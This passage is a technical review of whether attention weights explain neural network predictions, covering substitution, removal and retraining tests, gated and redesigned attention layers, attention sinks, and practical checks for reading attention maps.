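Here $a_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability.

The researchers first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small, even when one word had received a large weight. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

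They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without moving the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.01 both times.

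The results differed on one task, detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the model concluded that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find substitute weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are such strong evidence that the model has to attend to them.

They also compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, two other measures of importance. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The ranges in the table cover the two classes in each task.

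| Task | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, deletion | Words processed separately, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |

When the model processed each word separately (last column), attention agreed much better with the gradients. This suggests that τ is lower in a recurrent network because the hidden state at one word can contain information from another. For example, the hidden state at "was" can contain information from "waste", so a weight on "was" may partly reflect "waste". Long texts also lower τ because they contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary. But this explains the result less well, since it should also lower the agreement between gradients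 and deletion, which was generally higher by 0.2 or more.

### Why very different weights can give the same answer

The formula for $\hat{y}$ shows how this happens. Let $z_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ be the number that word $t$ would pass to the sigmoid if it had all the attention. The model outputs $\sigma(\sum_t a_t z_t)$. If every $z_t$ in a review lies between −5 and −4, the probability of "positive" will be between 0.7% and 1.8% whatever the weights are. A recurrent network can easily produce such similar values, because it spreads the evidence over many hidden states. The attention map would still highlight particular words, although moving the attention to other words would barely change the prediction.

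The sigmoid can also hide a large change in the model's score. Suppose the original weights produce a score of −4.6 and the substitutes produce −8. The probability falls from 1% to 0.03%, which is within the allowed 0.01, but the evidence for "negative" has become much stronger. The test is therefore lenient when a model is already confident.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, add that the search had a lot of freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 words, while a yes-or-no prediction depends on a single number. As in BERT's heads, many different sets of weights therefore give exactly the same output. The search could also set the weights separately for each text.

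They also object that the component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so substitutes imposed from outside may be weights that the model would never produce. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that several explanations may be valid at once. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", attending to either word could justify a favorable prediction, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

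Substituted weights can show that a model didn't need to attend to a word, but not that it ignored the word when it ran normally. Here the model still called the review negative without attending to "waste", but in its normal run much of the information it used came from the hidden state at that word.

### Removing items until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set some of the weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, rather than inventing new weights. For example, removing the largest of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Their models assigned questions to ten topics or predicted the ratings of films, businesses and products. None of the models was a transformer; some used recurrent networks, some used convolutional networks that combine each word only with its close neighbors, and some processed each word separately.

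The first test used recurrent models whose last attention layer weighted whole sentences, and it removed one sentence at a time. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the top-ranked sentence changed the decision and removing a random one didn't. The reverse was much rarer. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. A large weight was thus a sign of greater importance, but the top-ranked sentence was seldom decisive on its own.

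Several sentences may support the same decision, so removing only the one with the highest attention weight may not change it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. If the weights rank items well by importance, removing a few should be enough. The researchers compared this order with a random order and with one based on the gradient of the model's confidence with respect to each weight.

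Ordering the weights by size often changed the decision sooner than a random order did, but later than ordering them by gradient. In each of the 16 models that combined information from neighboring or distant words, the gradient order changed the decision first in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Ordering by the gradient multiplied by the weight often worked slightly better than ordering by the gradient alone.

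The gradient has an advantage here because it reflects which way an item pushes the decision. Suppose a model predicts five stars, and a sentence with a weight of 0.4 pushes toward three stars while one with a weight of 0.1 pushes strongly toward five. Removing the first sentence strengthens the five-star prediction. The attention weight does not reflect this direction, just as it does not reflect the direction of a value vector in a transformer.

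The effect also depended on how much the model mixed information between words before the attention layer. Recurrent models that attended directly to words often kept their decision until a large fraction of the words had been removed. Convolutional models changed their decision much sooner, and models that processed each word separately changed theirs even sooner. In the models that processed words separately, attention ranked words about as well as the gradient did, or better. These models were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent models.

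These comparisons show only that a better ranking than attention exists. Finding the smallest set of items whose removal changes a decision would require testing every combination, and 20 sentences have over a million. Counting changed decisions is also a coarse measure, because a removal could cut the model's confidence from 95% to 55% without changing its decision.

### Training a model to attend elsewhere

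Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted alternatives that a model could produce by itself. They worked with the same kind of recurrent network as Jain and Wallace, on six yes-or-no tasks. First they trained versions that had to give every word the same weight, to see whether attention was useful at all. For four of the tasks, they also trained versions to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The training loss for each text was

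$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original. The first term measures how far apart their predictions are, the second how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The table shows F1 scores, with the best imitators whose weights diverged from the original's by at least 0.4 on average.

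| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Trained to attend elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 |
| Type of anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – |

On the last two tasks, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these tasks can't show whether attention explains predictions, because the models hardly depend on it. This is a fair objection to using them as test cases, but it doesn't help someone reading an attention map from such a model, because the map looks as meaningful as any other.

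The last column supports Jain and Wallace more than the paper's title suggests. On film reviews, a stronger setting raised the divergence to 0.615, near the maximum, and the F1 score was still 0.905. Ordinary training can thus produce a model that predicts equally well but attends to quite different words. On diabetes, however, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered the F1 score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but found that searching for alternative weights separately for each text had made it look easier than it is.

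They also trained eight copies of the original model from different random starting points. On single sentences, the copies attended to similar words. On records of patients without diabetes, the copies' attention weights varied widely, even though nobody had tried to make them differ. This makes the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less surprising.

### Do the learned weights pick out informative words?

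In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from one model and built them into a simpler network that looks at each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler network too. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
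| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. It did badly with the imitators' weights on every task but anemia, where those weights had stayed closer to the original model's.

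The imitators' weights can do badly on this test and still be faithful. An imitator can learn to copy information about "waste" into the hidden state at "was" and then attend to "was". The simpler network, which sees only the word "was", can't use that information. The test therefore measures whether the highlighted words are good evidence by themselves, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

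Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found signs of this copying. They estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the model's output. In recurrent networks, more informative hidden states tended to get larger weights, even after the researchers altered the attention much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had. So the weights could be a good guide to which hidden states matter but a poor guide to which words do.

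This result depended on how the model computed its attention scores. It was strongest for additive attention, an older method that passes each hidden state through a small network, and weaker for the scaled dot products that transformers use. Nearly equal weights also ranked the hidden states unreliably. However, Jain and Wallace report generally similar results for additive and dot-product attention, so it isn't clear how much the scoring method matters.

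### Removing heads from a transformer

Changing one attention map in a transformer leaves all the other heads as they were. Many researchers have therefore asked the simpler question of whether a head matters at all, and Kadem and Zheng review their work. Michel and colleagues set the output of BERT's 144 heads to zero, one head at a time, and found that most contributed little to performance. Voita and colleagues gave each head a switch that training could turn off, added a penalty for using many heads, and could also remove most heads without a severe loss in performance.

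A weight of 0.95 in one of these heads may therefore barely affect the answer, though redundancy between heads could also explain the finding. The result also depends on the test data. For example, removing induction heads might change predictions little on news articles but a lot on text full of repetition.

The result also depends on how a head is removed. Suppose a head adds 4.9, 5.0 or 5.1 to some coordinate, depending on the input. Setting its output to zero removes about 5, which later layers were trained to work with, and can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average of 5.0 changes it by at most 0.1. If zeroing harms predictions and averaging doesn't, the model relies on the constant but not on whatever the head's attention picks out in a particular text. Kadem and Zheng note that using averages only partly solves the problem of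 unfamiliar states.

Removing a head removes its value vectors along with its attention weights. To test whether the weights matter, researchers have to keep the head and change where it attends.

### Turning up attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in four text-generating language models. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence. If more attention to these function tokens improved predictions, that would suggest the weights themselves help the model predict. They added a bonus $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers, which multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta}$ relative to other tokens.

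They report that with $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in Meta's OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. They then measured how much predictions worsened with distance.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |
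| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5 points worse |

The drop in the largest model may be noise. The bonus was only 0.1, which multiplies the relative weights by 1.1, and the result comes from two seeds.

The size of the shift in attention is also uncertain. A bonus of 2 should multiply a function token's weight by 7.4 relative to other tokens. With the other scores unchanged, this would produce an overall rise of about 20% only if function tokens already held around 80% of the attention. OPT's starting value, 0.0113, equals the study's average for all tokens five positions back, so the reported rise may include tokens that received no bonus. Dangal and Shakya didn't check the shift at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where an attention sink could have absorbed much of it.

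Function tokens did affect some models' predictions. Replacing the prepositions in the 50 tokens before a word lowered the probability OPT gave that word by 0.094, while replacing the same number of content words lowered it by 0.063. Inserting commas where a clause might end also harmed predictions less than inserting content words at random, although the difference in position could explain part of this. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information stored in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive.

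That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Training has already adjusted the attention scores to reduce the model's error, so a small change in either direction should make little difference on average, even for a token the model needs. A large increase might well do harm. Blocking attention to function tokens would be a better test of whether the model needs it. The experiment does show that attention can shift without consistently changing the predictions, at least in models of up to 3.2 billion parameters when every head gets the same bonus.

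The last experiment compared attention with memory for facts. Each prompt contained four invented names in similar sentences, and the model had to prefer the right one. Llama-3.2-1B succeeded in 35.5% of trials when the fact was 10 tokens back and in 58.5% when it was 80 tokens back. OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84%. Average attention fell steeply over the same distances, so it was a poor predictor of what the models could retrieve, though the longer prompts also changed the spacing between the facts.

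Dangal and Shakya put more emphasis on the gap between the two models. OPT's attention declined less with distance than Llama's, and OPT was better at retrieving distant facts. This is what one would expect from the models' attention, though Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite.

### Models in which the most attended inputs matter most

Attention does pass removal tests in some models. Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026), in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*, built a model that forecasts flu activity from 36 weeks of figures and news headlines. The figures and text attend to each other. The researchers masked the three weeks with the most attention, the three with the least, or three random weeks, and measured how much the squared error of the forecasts increased.

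| Source of the queries | Most attended | Random | Least attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Figures | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The order was the same in both directions and for any number of masked weeks from 1 to 12. In the largest effect, masking more than doubled the model's average error of about 1.12. But the weeks that mattered most in that case were overwhelmingly the most recent ones, and losing recent data would harm almost any forecast. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate the effect of attention from that of recency. A stricter test would compare weeks that are equally recent but receive different amounts of attention.

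In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) predicted the next measurements of hospital patients, such as heart rate or blood acidity. They set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaled the others, as Serrano and Smith had done. The squared error rose by 0.042, about 18 times its usual level of 0.0023. Removing the three least attended variables changed the error by only 0.00001.

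The second result is nearly guaranteed, because removing weights close to zero can hardly change a weighted sum. The first result is less striking than it looks, because the test can replace almost the entire input. In one prediction of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the top three variables held 91% of the attention, so removing them would multiply every remaining weight by 11. Joshi and Hauskrecht didn't compare the result with removing random variables or with a gradient ranking.

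Still, attention is probably more informative in this model than in a large language model. Each variable's vector contains only that variable's own recent history, so a weight on the heart rate vector applies only to heart rate data. The model has two attention steps that run side by side, one for recent values and one for recent trends. Each output passes through a small network and a linear layer, and the model adds the results to the last measurement. No later attention layer can mix the information again or make up for what the test removed. A numerical forecast also shows small changes that would not alter a yes-or-no decision.

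The older experiments fit this account. Attention agreed better with gradients in Jain and Wallace's models when they processed words separately, and it ranked words better in Serrano and Smith's models under the same condition. The flu model fits less well. Its attention step comes after a four-layer transformer and before a two-layer one, so a shallow design can't explain its strong result. The recency of the masked weeks is a more likely explanation.

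Even in the hospital model, the effect depended heavily on the variable. Removing the top three inputs multiplied the error for blood oxygen saturation by 131 but raised the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, by only 19%.

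## Do redesigned attention layers give weights that are easier to trust?

A head with nothing to add usually attends to a sink, but several newer attention layers give it another way to add nothing. These layers' attention maps look cleaner, but they don't necessarily show more accurately what the model used.

### Closing a gate instead of attending to a sink

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $o_i$ by a gate:

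$$\tilde{o}_i = g_i \odot o_i, \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g x_i)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whatever its attention weights are.

The table shows the average gate value and the average attention weight on the first token for several gates tested in language models with 15 billion parameters.

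| Gate | Gate value | First-token weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On the output, one value per coordinate | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the output, one value per head | 0.172 | 7.3% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The gate in the last row takes the same input as the most effective gate but can't close, and the sink stays almost as strong as without a gate. This is good evidence that sinks serve as no-ops. A gate on the value vectors can close, but it shrinks a token's value vector for every query, so a head that uses the token for one query but not for another still needs somewhere else to attend. The value gate cut the largest activations from 1,053 to 125 on average but left a sizeable sink, so here, as in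 GPT-2, the sink didn't depend entirely on massive activations.

The best gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. In layer 21, the first token's share of attention fell from 83% to 4%. But large weights remained in the last layer, where the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to individual tokens.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models with about one million parameters and found that gating didn't reproduce the published effect, so scale may matter. Changing the training objective alone removed almost all of the attention sink.

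### A weaker sink in the same place

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained pairs of Pythia models with 410 million parameters, where one model in each pair had an output gate and the other did not. They replaced one token in a text with an end-of-text marker and checked where the strongest sink formed. It formed on the marker in 88% to 95% of tests without the gate and 71% to 99% with it, depending on the marker's position. The gate reduced the attention the marker received by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. For a marker three quarters of the way through the text, the average weight fell from 0.237 to 0.086.

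The gate mostly weakened this sink without moving it. On a heatmap that scales its colors to the largest value, the weaker sink could look as prominent as before. Without an inserted marker, gating did affect where the strongest sink was. It was the first token in 58% of tests of the ordinary model but only 17% of tests of the gated one.

### Large weights behind a closed gate

Gating adds a way to misread an attention map. The map shows the weights before the gate acts, so a head can give a word a weight of 0.9 and still pass on almost nothing. If the gate has one value per head and that value is 0.02, the word's effective weight is 0.018.

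A gate with one value per coordinate can reverse which of two tokens contributes more to the output. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to tokens with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3). Ignoring the output matrix, the first token contributes 64% of the output's squared length and the second 36%. A gate of (0.05, 0.9) changes the output from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.04, 0.54), and the second token now contributes over 99%. To calculate contributions in a gated model, a reader has to replace $W_O v_j$ with $W_O(g_i \odot v_j)$.

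In the best model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the average gate value was 0.116, and most values were near 0. A larger output matrix can compensate for a constant reduction, so this average doesn't mean that the model discards 88% of its heads' output. But the gate varies with the query, so two equally large weights in the same column of an attention map can have very different effects.

The gate also doesn't necessarily close only on sinks. Kim and colleagues split the attention output of a gated model with 1 billion parameters into patterns across tokens, some of which closely followed the columns of heavily attended tokens. The gate kept 4.7% of the energy (squared length) of those patterns and 4.4% of the energy of the others. When they instead gave every coordinate the same variance, the gate kept 74% and 94.5% respectively, so it did weaken the sink-related differences between tokens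 more.

### A null option inside softmax

The null option that adds 1 to softmax's denominator has a more flexible version, in which each head learns the size of the added term:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Setting $b = 0$ gives the version with 1. If all the scores are far below $b$, every weight is close to zero and the head adds almost nothing.

This is closely related to gating. If $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials in ordinary softmax, the new weight equals the ordinary weight multiplied by $Z_i/(Z_i + e^b)$. That factor acts as a gate with one value per head, and it opens when the scores are high. Unlike in ordinary gating, these weights already include the gate, so a reader can see that a head is nearly switched off when its row adds up to 0.1, provided the plotting software doesn't rescale each row to 1.

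Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, object that $b$ is the same for every input. The factor $Z_i/(Z_i + e^b)$ still changes with the scores, which weakens the objection. But in their experiments, the added term reduced the first token's weight, while the null option and the first token together still took a substantial share.

They propose rescaling the weights after softmax instead:

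$$a'_{ij} = \alpha_i\, a_{ij} + \frac{\bar{\alpha} - \alpha_i}{N}$$

The model computes the scale $\alpha_i$ from the current token's vector. The running average of this scale is $\bar{\alpha}$, and $N$ is the length of the text. A query near the start of a long text can switch the head off by making $\alpha_i$ small. For the last query, however, the weights add up to $\bar{\alpha}$ whatever $\alpha_i$ is, so a small $\alpha_i$ spreads the head's attention evenly instead of switching it off.

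The formula can also produce weights above 1 and below 0. For four tokens with $\alpha_i = 1.5$ and $\bar{\alpha} = 1$, it changes ordinary weights of 0.91, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03 to 1.24, −0.08, −0.08 and −0.08.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes another option, clipping, which stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off whatever falls outside. For example, it could replace each weight $a$ with $1.1a - 0.1$ and set negative results to 0, which removes any weight below about 0.09. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens would then give each of them a weight of exactly 0, making the head a no-op.

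Applying such a formula to a model already trained with softmax has little effect. Kim and colleagues tested this with Softpick, a replacement for softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1. When they changed only the formula in an ordinary model, keeping its scores and value vectors, their measures of concentration changed by less than 2%. In the layers they examined, the first token already had the highest score for 79% to 94% of queries.

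Training with Softpick from the start had a much larger effect. In a 340-million-parameter model, the eight most attended positions in a head received 20% of the total weight, compared with 63% in a matching softmax model. The first token had the highest score for fewer than 1% of queries. The model had learned different scores, and no later correction to a softmax attention map could reproduce them.

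### Subtracting and averaging attention

Differential attention computes two softmax maps with separate queries and keys, then subtracts one from the other:

$$a_{ij} = a^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_{ij}$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ times a second attention map from the first, where $\lambda$ is a learned number, gives rows that add up to $1-\lambda$. If the two maps are the same and $\lambda$ is 1, they cancel and the head's output is zero. More often, the subtraction reduces the weight that the maps share. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a sink with a weight of 0.7 in both maps ends up at 0.14, while a word with 0.20 in the first and 0.02 in the second ends up at 0.184. A word with 0.02 in the first and 0.20 in the second ends up at −0.14.

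Cog attention produces negative weights by applying softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restoring their signs. Scores of 2, 1 and −2 become weights of 0.42, 0.16 and −0.42, so the worst match gets as large a weight as the best one, but with the opposite sign. Positive and negative terms can cancel, which lets the head contribute nothing (a no-op).

Negative weights are common. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) found that the weight on the beginning-of-sequence marker was negative in 50% of cases with Cog attention and 41% with differential attention. A negative weight means that the head subtracts the token's value vector. If that vector points away from the output, subtracting it pushes the output further in the direction it already points, so a negative weight doesn't mean that the token is irrelevant or works against the output. A reader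 who sorts tokens from highest to lowest weight would put a token with −0.4 last, although it may matter as much as one with 0.4.

Kobyzev's team worry that subtraction removes too much attention from special tokens, which a model may need. Their own design averages several sets of scores before softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{r=1}^{S} \frac{q_i^{(r)} \cdot k_j^{(r)}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

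They describe this as averaging out noise in the scores. The weights stay positive and add up to 1, so a head still needs an attention sink or cancellation to add nothing.

The design is also closer to ordinary attention than its name suggests. To avoid extra parameters, each of the $S$ queries has only $1/S$ of the usual number of coordinates. Joined end to end, they form one query of the usual length, and the short dot products add up to the ordinary dot product. Apart from positional encoding, the design is therefore standard attention with every score divided by a further $\sqrt{S}$, or about 2.8 for the eight sets in the main experiments. Larger values in the query and key matrices could undo that division, so any lasting difference must come from how the model trains or from the positional encoding.

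In models with 1.2 billion parameters, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 47.2% with ordinary attention, 47.6% with differential attention and 48.9% with averaged scores. Averaging the scores reduced attention to special tokens and punctuation, but by less than differential attention did.

### Registers move the sinks off the image

Register tokens are extra learned tokens that a vision transformer processes along with the image patches and discards at the end. They leave the attention formula unchanged. A head can attend to a register with a short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the head's output, instead of using a background patch for the same purpose.

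*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports that in a version of DINOv2 with four registers, the registers took over nearly all of the sinks' attention. Most of these register sinks were no-ops, and a smaller group were broadcast sinks. This makes the patches in an attention map look cleaner, but the heads still put much of their attention on tokens that aren't part of the image. Suppose the registers receive 0.90 of a query's attention and one patch receives 0.02. A map that leaves out the registers and rescales the patches to sum to 1 would show that patch at 0.20.

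Gating had a less expected effect on image models. The same researchers trained vision transformers with and without an output gate, then counted the heads in which at least 90% of queries gave half or more of their attention to the same token. With the gate, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00 per image, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The researchers suggest that a gate gives heads a direct way to suppress an update but no new way to share information with every patch.

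The rise in broadcast sinks is the better supported of the two results, although each figure comes from a single trained model. Under a stricter rule that covers every query, broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image, while the ungated model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image to begin with.

The new sinks may not all broadcast something. The classification depends only on the length of a sink's value vector, so it leaves out the effect of the gate. In a gated model, a head can attend to an ordinary value vector and then close the gate, so some of the 3.80 sinks could be a new kind of no-op. Measuring the heads' outputs after the gate would settle this.

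### Which models use these designs

Some large language models already use redesigned attention. Kim and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the output gate, and Bae and colleagues report that OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS uses the learned term in softmax's denominator. Attention maps from the two models therefore have to be read differently, because the weights include the head's overall strength in GPT-OSS but not in Qwen3-Next.

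Rizwan and colleagues describe Moonshot's Kimi K3 as having 93 layers, 24 of which use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size store. Those layers don't compute a softmax weight for each earlier token, so an ordinary attention map covers only about a quarter of the model's layers.

### Do the new weights agree better with interventions?

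Most of the evidence for these designs concerns accuracy or how the attention maps look. Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy, training stability and the first token's weight. Kobyzev and colleagues measured accuracy and how much attention each type of token received. Bae and colleagues found a lower first-token weight and infer that their design's weights better reflect relevance, but the attention could have moved to other tokens the model doesn't need.

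A fair test would train two models that differ only in their attention layer, rank the tokens by weight in each, and remove the highest-ranked ones. The ordinary model's ranking should leave out the first token, because readers can already ignore a known sink without a redesign. The new design would have to rank the remaining tokens better. For a gated model, the test should also compare the raw weights with contributions calculated after the gate.

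*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* combines a new design with interventions in a small experiment on a two-layer model that had to copy one token to every position. The researchers added a pathway that pools all the tokens into a single vector and sends it to every position. They also penalized attention for sending shared updates. The second layer's attention weight on the token to be copied fell from about 0.69 to 0.008. Removing that layer's attention output then left the error unchanged at 0.36, while removing its new pathway raised it to 1.65.

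The low attention weight was accurate in one sense, since attention no longer carried the information. But the copied token still determined what every position received. When the new pathway pooled the tokens, it gave the copied token an average weight of 0.65, and an attention map doesn't include these pooling weights.

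## How can a reader tell signal from artifact in an attention map?

Researchers often use attention maps to study which source words a translation model draws on. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) set out to do this for NLLB-200, Meta's model for translating between 200 languages. They found that most of the attention went to tokens with no content.

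At each step of writing a translation, the model NLLB-200 uses cross-attention to assign weights to the source tokens. Mutisya and Mugane used the 600-million-parameter version to translate 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Non-content tokens (special tokens, language tags and punctuation) received 83% to 91% of the cross-attention, and the end-of-sentence marker alone received 78% to 87%. In a smaller test with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, non-content tokens received 80% to 83%.

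### What filtering did to the NLLB-200 maps

To see the words, Mutisya and Mugane set the weights of non-content tokens to zero and rescaled the rest:

$$a^*_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,m_j}{\sum_l a_{il}\,m_l}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 for a content token and 0 for any other. Suppose the end marker has a weight of 0.85, a comma 0.03, "river" 0.08 and "wide" 0.04. After filtering, "river" has 0.67 and "wide" has 0.33.

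Mutisya and Mugane then averaged each sentence's weights over all the decoder's steps and calculated the cosine between this average and an even distribution. Filtering raised the cosine from 36.7% to 70.7% when the decoder received the correct translation so far, and from 28.7% to 53.8% when it continued its own output. They conclude that raw maps understate "content-level similarity" by nearly half.

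That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure rises almost automatically when a filter removes the largest weight. For $n$ weights that sum to 1, the cosine with an even distribution is $1/(\sqrt{n}\,\|a\|)$. If one of 22 tokens has a weight of 0.83 and the others share the rest equally, the cosine is 26%. Removing that token raises it to 100%, even though the remaining tokens all have the same weight. The cosine would fall only if another token dominated the rest.

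Because the measure averages over the decoder's steps, a decoder that attended to each source word in turn, one per step, would also score 100%. The measure therefore can't distinguish a perfect word-by-word alignment from no alignment.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Content tokens receive 9% to 17% of the attention in its main table but 30% to 35% in a later passage. Language tags receive 1.5% to 2% in the table and roughly 40% to 45% in the text. The paper calls attention "more diffuse" when the decoder continues its own output, although the lower cosine means it was more concentrated. It also reports average entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits, while sentences averaging 22.4 tokens allow at most about 4.5 bits.

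The large weight on the end marker appears in all eight languages, so that finding seems sound. The comparisons between languages are much less secure. For example, Mutisya and Mugane link Somali's word order to its high entropy, but that entropy value is one of the impossible ones. Two better tests of the filter would be comparing the filtered weights with human word alignments, and replacing source words and recording which words of the translation change.

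### Six checks, from cheap to expensive

Filtering deals with only one kind of artifact. A reader can rule out others by working through these checks in order:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Look at single heads | Patterns that averaging created or hid |
| 2. Mark the sinks | Tokens that draw attention from most queries whatever the text |
| 3. Compare with empty or shuffled content | Weight due to position or token type |
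| 4. Weigh tokens by their value vectors | Large weights that add little to the head's output |
| 5. Change the token, and change others as a control | Tokens that the prediction doesn't depend on |
| 6. Repeat with paraphrases and other training runs | Accidents of one wording or one model |

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no standard way to plot self-attention. Averaging the heads can dilute a useful pattern. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the text, 27, 21 and 25 yards, but the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

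Someone who searches hundreds of single-head maps will probably find one that highlights the expected word, so it is better to choose the head beforehand, using other examples.

To mark sinks, a reader can calculate each token's sink score, which is the average weight it gets from itself and all later tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens, the score of token $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}$$

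The score of a token near the end of the sequence is less reliable because it averages few terms. The definition from Su and colleagues excludes heavily attended tokens that carry relevant content.

Massive activations are not a safe substitute for this score. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines language models that receive a network, such as papers linked by citations, as a series of tokens. The tokens with massive activations didn't necessarily get the most attention. In one model, LLaGA, the two tokens with the most extreme activations were always padding, which fills unused places in the input. These padding tokens got more attention when the input contained fewer real tokens.

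Calibration and contribution weights cover the next two checks, but neither shows whether the prediction depends on the token.

A removal test needs a control because deleting anything may disturb the model. LLaGA correctly classified 77.00% of one set of research papers. Its accuracy stayed at 77.00% when Zhang and colleagues removed the two padding tokens, but fell to 74.36% on average when they removed two other tokens at random. This difference suggests that LLaGA relied less on the padding tokens than on the others.

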